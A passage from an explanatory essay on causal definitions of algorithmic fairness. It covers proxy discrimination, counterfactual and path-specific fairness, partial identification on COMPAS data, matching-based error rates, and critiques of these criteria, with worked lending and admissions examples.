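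Kilbertus and colleagues describe a causal analogue of equalised odds, which accepts a protected attribute's influence on a score only if it passes through the outcome. The two criteria can give different results. In scenario II, R̃ has exactly equal error rates but fails the causal version because the lender uses each applicant's group to calculate it.

The definition of unresolved discrimination has a gap because it covers only the attribute's causal effects. Surnames can reveal ethnicity although ethnicity does not cause them, so a lender could score people by surname without meeting the definition.

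### Removing the influence of a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a more permissive approach, which accepts every influence of the attribute except those that pass through a feature someone has designated as a proxy. To test for proxy discrimination, we imagine setting the proxy, P, to a chosen value for everyone and letting the consequences follow. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination if its distribution is the same whichever value we choose:

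P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)), for all values p and p′

The notation "do" marks an intervention. People who live in a district may differ from others in many ways, but do(P = p) represents what would happen if we placed people there regardless of who they are.

Here is a version of their linear example. Banks opened branches in district 1 two years earlier than in district 2, so living in district 1 adds two years to an applicant's credit history, X. Belonging to group 1 adds another year for unrelated reasons. If P is 1 in district 1 and 0 in district 2, and A is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, then

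X = A + 2P + N

where N stands for everything else that affects credit history. The lender's score is a weighted sum of district and credit history:

R = λ_P × P + λ × X

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = (λ_P + 2λ) × P + λ × (A + N)

The district has no overall influence if λ_P = −2λ, which makes the score λ(X − 2P). If the district adds β years instead of two, this score becomes λ(X − βP). The lender can still choose λ to make the score as accurate as possible.

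Under this rule, an applicant in district 1 with seven years of credit history gets the same score as one in district 2 with five. If the lender deleted the district and used X alone, the applicant in district 1 would keep the two-year advantage. So the lender has to read the proxy to remove its influence. Deleting a proxy is enough only if it doesn't affect any other feature.

An input-switch test can therefore give the opposite verdict. If we change "district 2" to "district 1" on the second applicant's form and leave the credit history at five years, X − 2P falls from 5 to 3. The test correctly shows that the lender uses the district. But if the applicant had really lived in district 1, the credit history would have been seven years and the score would still have been 5. A lender that used X alone would pass the switch test but still exhibit proxy discrimination.

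A lender can easily get β wrong. Suppose that the groups are equally large and 90% of each lives in its own district. Average credit histories then differ between the districts by 2.8 years, partly because district 1 has more members of group 1. A lender that subtracted 2.8 would overcorrect. To estimate β correctly, it would have to compare people from the same group who live in different districts, which requires data on group membership even though the final rule does not.

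Removing the influence of the attribute itself can require the attribute at decision time. Suppose that the lender accepts education, E, as resolving, and that

X = α × A + β × E + N

The lender wants to keep the part of X that comes from education and remove the part that comes directly from group. If it knows each applicant's group, it can use X − αA. This correction has the same form as X3 − A in scenario II, and a US lender that made it by race would probably be breaking the law. Kilbertus and colleagues found no general way to remove one part without the other when the lender doesn't know each applicant's group, and the obvious solution then is to drop X.

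These calculations assume that influences add together. The method also works for some other relationships, such as a proxy that multiplies a feature by a known amount, but not for every way a proxy could affect a feature. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

### What if the applicant had belonged to the other group?

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three co-authors proposed in 2017, applies to individuals. It requires the chance of approval to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group:

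P(Ŷ would be 1 if A were a′ | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Suppose an applicant's income in thousands is 30 + 10A + N, where A is again 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. The lender approves incomes above 40. An applicant in group 2 earns 35. To find out whether the lender's rule is fair to this person, we take three steps:

1. Work out the unobserved part: N = 35 − 30 = 5.
2. Change the group from 2 to 1 and keep N the same.
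3. Recalculate the income, which is now 30 + 10 + 5 = 45.

The lender refuses this applicant but would have approved the same person in group 1, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. The rule would pass an input-switch test, because that test leaves income at 35. A counterfactually fair lender could score people on N instead, which is the same as setting the income cutoff 10,000 higher for group 1 than for group 2.

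In this example, scoring people on N also gives the groups equal approval rates. However, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects a published claim that the two criteria are equivalent. A lender that approved the richer half of group 1 and the poorer half of group 2 would satisfy demographic parity, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

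Whether a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies equalised odds depends on the causal graph. *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (Beigang, 2023) proves that under certain conditions such a predictor must violate both equalised odds and predictive parity. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that in other settings counterfactual fairness corresponds to a group criterion such as equalised odds. For example, suppose group has no effect on repayment or on any feature, but the lender has lost the files of half of group 2's repayers. A score based on those features is counterfactually fair, and in the remaining files it satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity.

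Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of the attribute, including influences that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness rules out only the influences along chosen paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores in two ways:

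race → opportunities → preparation → test score → decision

race → opportunities → test score → decision

An admissions committee might accept the first path, because better-prepared students do better at college, but object to the second, which could reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the test. Suppose a student scored 600, but in the other group would have scored 50 points more from better preparation and 30 more from coaching. Counterfactual fairness compares the decision at 600 with the decision at 680. Path-specific fairness for the second path compares the decision at 600 with the decision at 630, because it holds preparation fixed. With a cutoff of 650, the student is rejected at 600 and 630 but admitted at 680, so for this student the rule violates only counterfactual fairness.

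### What can we learn without a full causal model?

Nobody observes the same person growing up in two groups, so even an ideal experiment would leave some questions open. Suppose we assigned families to districts at random, and 60% of children from district 1 later qualified for a loan, compared with 40% from district 2. The experiment would be consistent with any share from 20% to 60% of children who would qualify if they grew up in district 1 but not if they grew up in district 2. The share must be at least 20% to account for the gap, and it can't be more than 60% because only 60% qualify in district 1.

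Partial identification means calculating such a range instead of a single answer. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed a method that works on categorical data and does not assume linear effects. An algorithm first searches for causal graphs that fit the data, and the researchers use their knowledge of the subject to eliminate implausible ones. They then sample many complete causal models that fit the remaining graphs and the data, calculate the effect of interest in each, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. Unobserved causes can be of any kind, because the researchers prove that a limited number of categories can represent them, with 17 being enough for four yes-or-no variables. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, the ranges contained the true effects.

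They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and counted scores above 5 as high. They separated the difference between groups into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through criminal record and current charge, and a "spurious" effect from causes that the attribute shares with the other variables. For instance, the neighbourhood where someone grew up may be related to both their race and their criminal record.

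| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Black compared with all others) | 0, by assumption of the graph | 0, by assumption of the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 points | 25.4 points |
| Sex (men compared with women) | 0, by assumption of the graph | −2.0 to 16.6 points | −12.8 to 15.2 points | 6.3 points |

Most of the result for race comes from the graph. If the direct and indirect effects are zero, the spurious effect must equal the whole observed difference, which anyone can calculate without a causal model. The graph has no arrow from race to criminal record, but Rho and colleagues mention that judges may treat the same conduct more strictly because of a defendant's race. If judges do, the graph needs that arrow, and part of the 25 points is an indirect effect.

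According to the method, being under 30 instead of over 30 directly raises the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points. This supports a direct effect of age, but the range is too wide to show much about its size. For sex, the ranges for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero, which is more typical of what data can show when the graph leaves several explanations open.

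Rho and colleagues argue that even a spurious effect can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score. If race and reoffending both depend on where people live, an algorithm could infer a defendant's postcode and treat Black defendants worse because of it. The surname example revealed this same gap in the definition of unresolved discrimination.

### Equal error rates among comparable people

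Causal reasoning can also change how we calculate error rates. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes comparing error rates only after matching, which selects members of each group so that the groups have the same distribution of other relevant characteristics.

Take a simplified version of scenario II with two income levels. In both groups, 80% of people with high incomes and 20% of people with low incomes would repay. The lender ignores group and approves everyone with a high income. Group 1 has 150 people with high incomes and 50 with low incomes, while group 2 has the reverse. To match the groups, we take 50 people at each income level from each group:

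| | Group 1, everyone | Group 2, everyone | Either group, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 120/130 = 92% | 40/70 = 57% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 30/70 = 43% | 10/130 = 8% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | 120/150 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |

Before matching, the lender satisfies predictive parity but violates equalised odds. Matching on income makes the groups' repayment rates equal, so the lender then satisfies both. Because the lender treats people with the same income alike, ordinary equalised odds gives the wrong result if we read it as a test of use, and the revised criterion gives the right one. The revised criterion can still detect a group-specific rule, because if the lender also approved low-income applicants in group 2, that group's matched true and false positive rates would both rise to 100%.

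However, matching is calculated from recorded data, so it cannot distinguish the two scenarios unless someone decides which column to match on. In scenario I, R* passes if we match people on R*, although it uses the attribute directly. If we match on the financial record instead, R̃ fails even though it uses only that record. With a threshold of zero, and both groups given the same mix of records as all applicants combined, the lender approves about 68% of matched repayers in group 1 and 95% in group 2. The rates differ because people with the same record are still more likely to repay if they belong to group 1. Beigang's proposal therefore resolves the conflict only when the matched characteristics account for the difference in repayment rates.

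*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) applies matching to COMPAS data. Among 8,732 Black and white defendants, the gaps in true and false positive rates added up to 42 percentage points. In 1,000 pairs matched on sex, age, number of prior convictions and current charge, they added up to 14 points, and the gap in predictive parity fell from 5 points to 3. Matching on broad categories of age and prior convictions instead of exact values left error-rate gaps that added up to 30 points.

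Part of the fall may be due to a change in the sample. In the closely matched pairs, 51% of defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of the original sample, and some people appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce biases of this kind and cannot account for hidden variables. In every version of the data, Black defendants who did not reoffend were still more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to get a high-risk score. Matching on prior convictions also treats them as an acceptable basis for comparison, so someone who thinks biased policing produced those convictions would not accept the smaller gap as the right one.

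### Who decides what the graph looks like?

All these criteria are open to the objection that people can disagree about the arrows and about which variables are resolving, and the data often cannot settle either dispute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* acknowledges that treating department choice as innocent in the Berkeley case is a strong moral claim, because some departments may have discouraged women from applying through discriminatory policies or a hostile environment. The admission rates would look the same whether or not this had happened.

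An interested party can also exploit the freedom to choose which variables count as resolving. In scenario I, a lender could store A + X2 in a column called "adjusted record" and declare that column resolving. Its score would then formally exhibit no unresolved discrimination. The definition allows this, so someone other than the lender needs to approve the list of resolving variables.

Kilbertus and colleagues reply that stating the assumptions openly gives people a reason to examine the data more closely and argue about specific claims. The thesis also develops ways to calculate how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could become if there were unobserved causes of up to a chosen strength. It applies them to data on law students and on staff of Britain's National Health Service. This helps when the arrows in a causal graph are uncertain, but it can't determine whether an influence is acceptable.

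The reply is strongest when only a small part of the causal graph is disputed. The arrows into a predictor represent its inputs, which an auditor can establish from the code. For example, if a lender uses only income, both sides can agree on how it makes decisions while disagreeing about why incomes differ.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise the deeper objection that race or sex may not be a separate trait that we could change while leaving the rest of a person's life as it was. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem*, a 2023 post on a statistics blog, summarises the view. Pearl wrote that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. On this view, he mistakenly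 treated race as skin colour or appearance alone, when society constructs it. If living in certain neighbourhoods and attending certain schools are part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, it makes little sense to draw an arrow from race to schooling and ask how strong the effect is.

In an example from Kilbertus's thesis, an employer rejects a pregnant woman's application, and we ask what would have happened if she had been a man. It is unclear whether we should imagine someone born male, someone the employer took for a man, or a pregnant man.

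One reply is to change the decision-maker's perception of a person rather than the person. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a researcher can change the name on a job application or conceal someone's appearance. Kilbertus and colleagues defined discrimination through proxies partly because it is easier to imagine changing a name or a district than someone's race.

This reply answers the objection to the input-switch test, but it leaves out some of what causal criteria were supposed to add, because changing a name on a form doesn't show how race affected the applicant's education or income. To study those effects, it may be better to ask about a specific event, such as what applicants' credit histories would be if banks had opened branches in both districts at the same time. The objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires saying what each person's life would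 have been like in another group.

### What causal fairness can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues also object to the consequences. They simulated 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores, and has a limited number of places. It values both how many students graduate and how many it admits from the disadvantaged group.

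For each causal criterion they considered, they found the admissions policy that best served these aims while satisfying the criterion. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The most extreme results came from counterfactual fairness and from path-specific fairness for the path that runs through opportunities and test scores but not preparation. Both forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score.

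To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. In the other group, this person might have had any test score. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance of admission across those scores to equal the highest chance, which is possible only if everyone in the other group has the highest chance too. The same argument in reverse applies to the first group, so everyone has the same chance and the college has to hold a lottery.

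The lottery result requires that race's effect on each person be unpredictable. In the earlier income example, belonging to the other group always changes income by 10,000, so a lender can satisfy counterfactual fairness with two cutoffs. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. Some versions of path-specific fairness also avoid the lottery because they require equality only on average across broader sets of people. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy path-specific fairness are worse on both aims than some alternative. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends this criticism to fairness criteria more generally.

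The loss is real, but it is not a reason to prefer ordinary equalised odds, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for that criterion. The comparison also depends on assuming that only graduation and diversity matter. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission through unequal schooling could accept fewer graduates to avoid it.

The better policies also face a legal difficulty. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that if a policy cannot be improved on both of the college's aims at once, it sets a threshold for each group. US colleges can no longer openly set different thresholds by race after *Students for Fair Admissions*, so the policies that outperform causal fairness may be unavailable to them. A college that treats test scores as a resolving variable can use a single cutoff without unresolved discrimination and without a lottery. It must then accept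 that some applicants score higher because of coaching, which is the influence that path-specific fairness was meant to remove.
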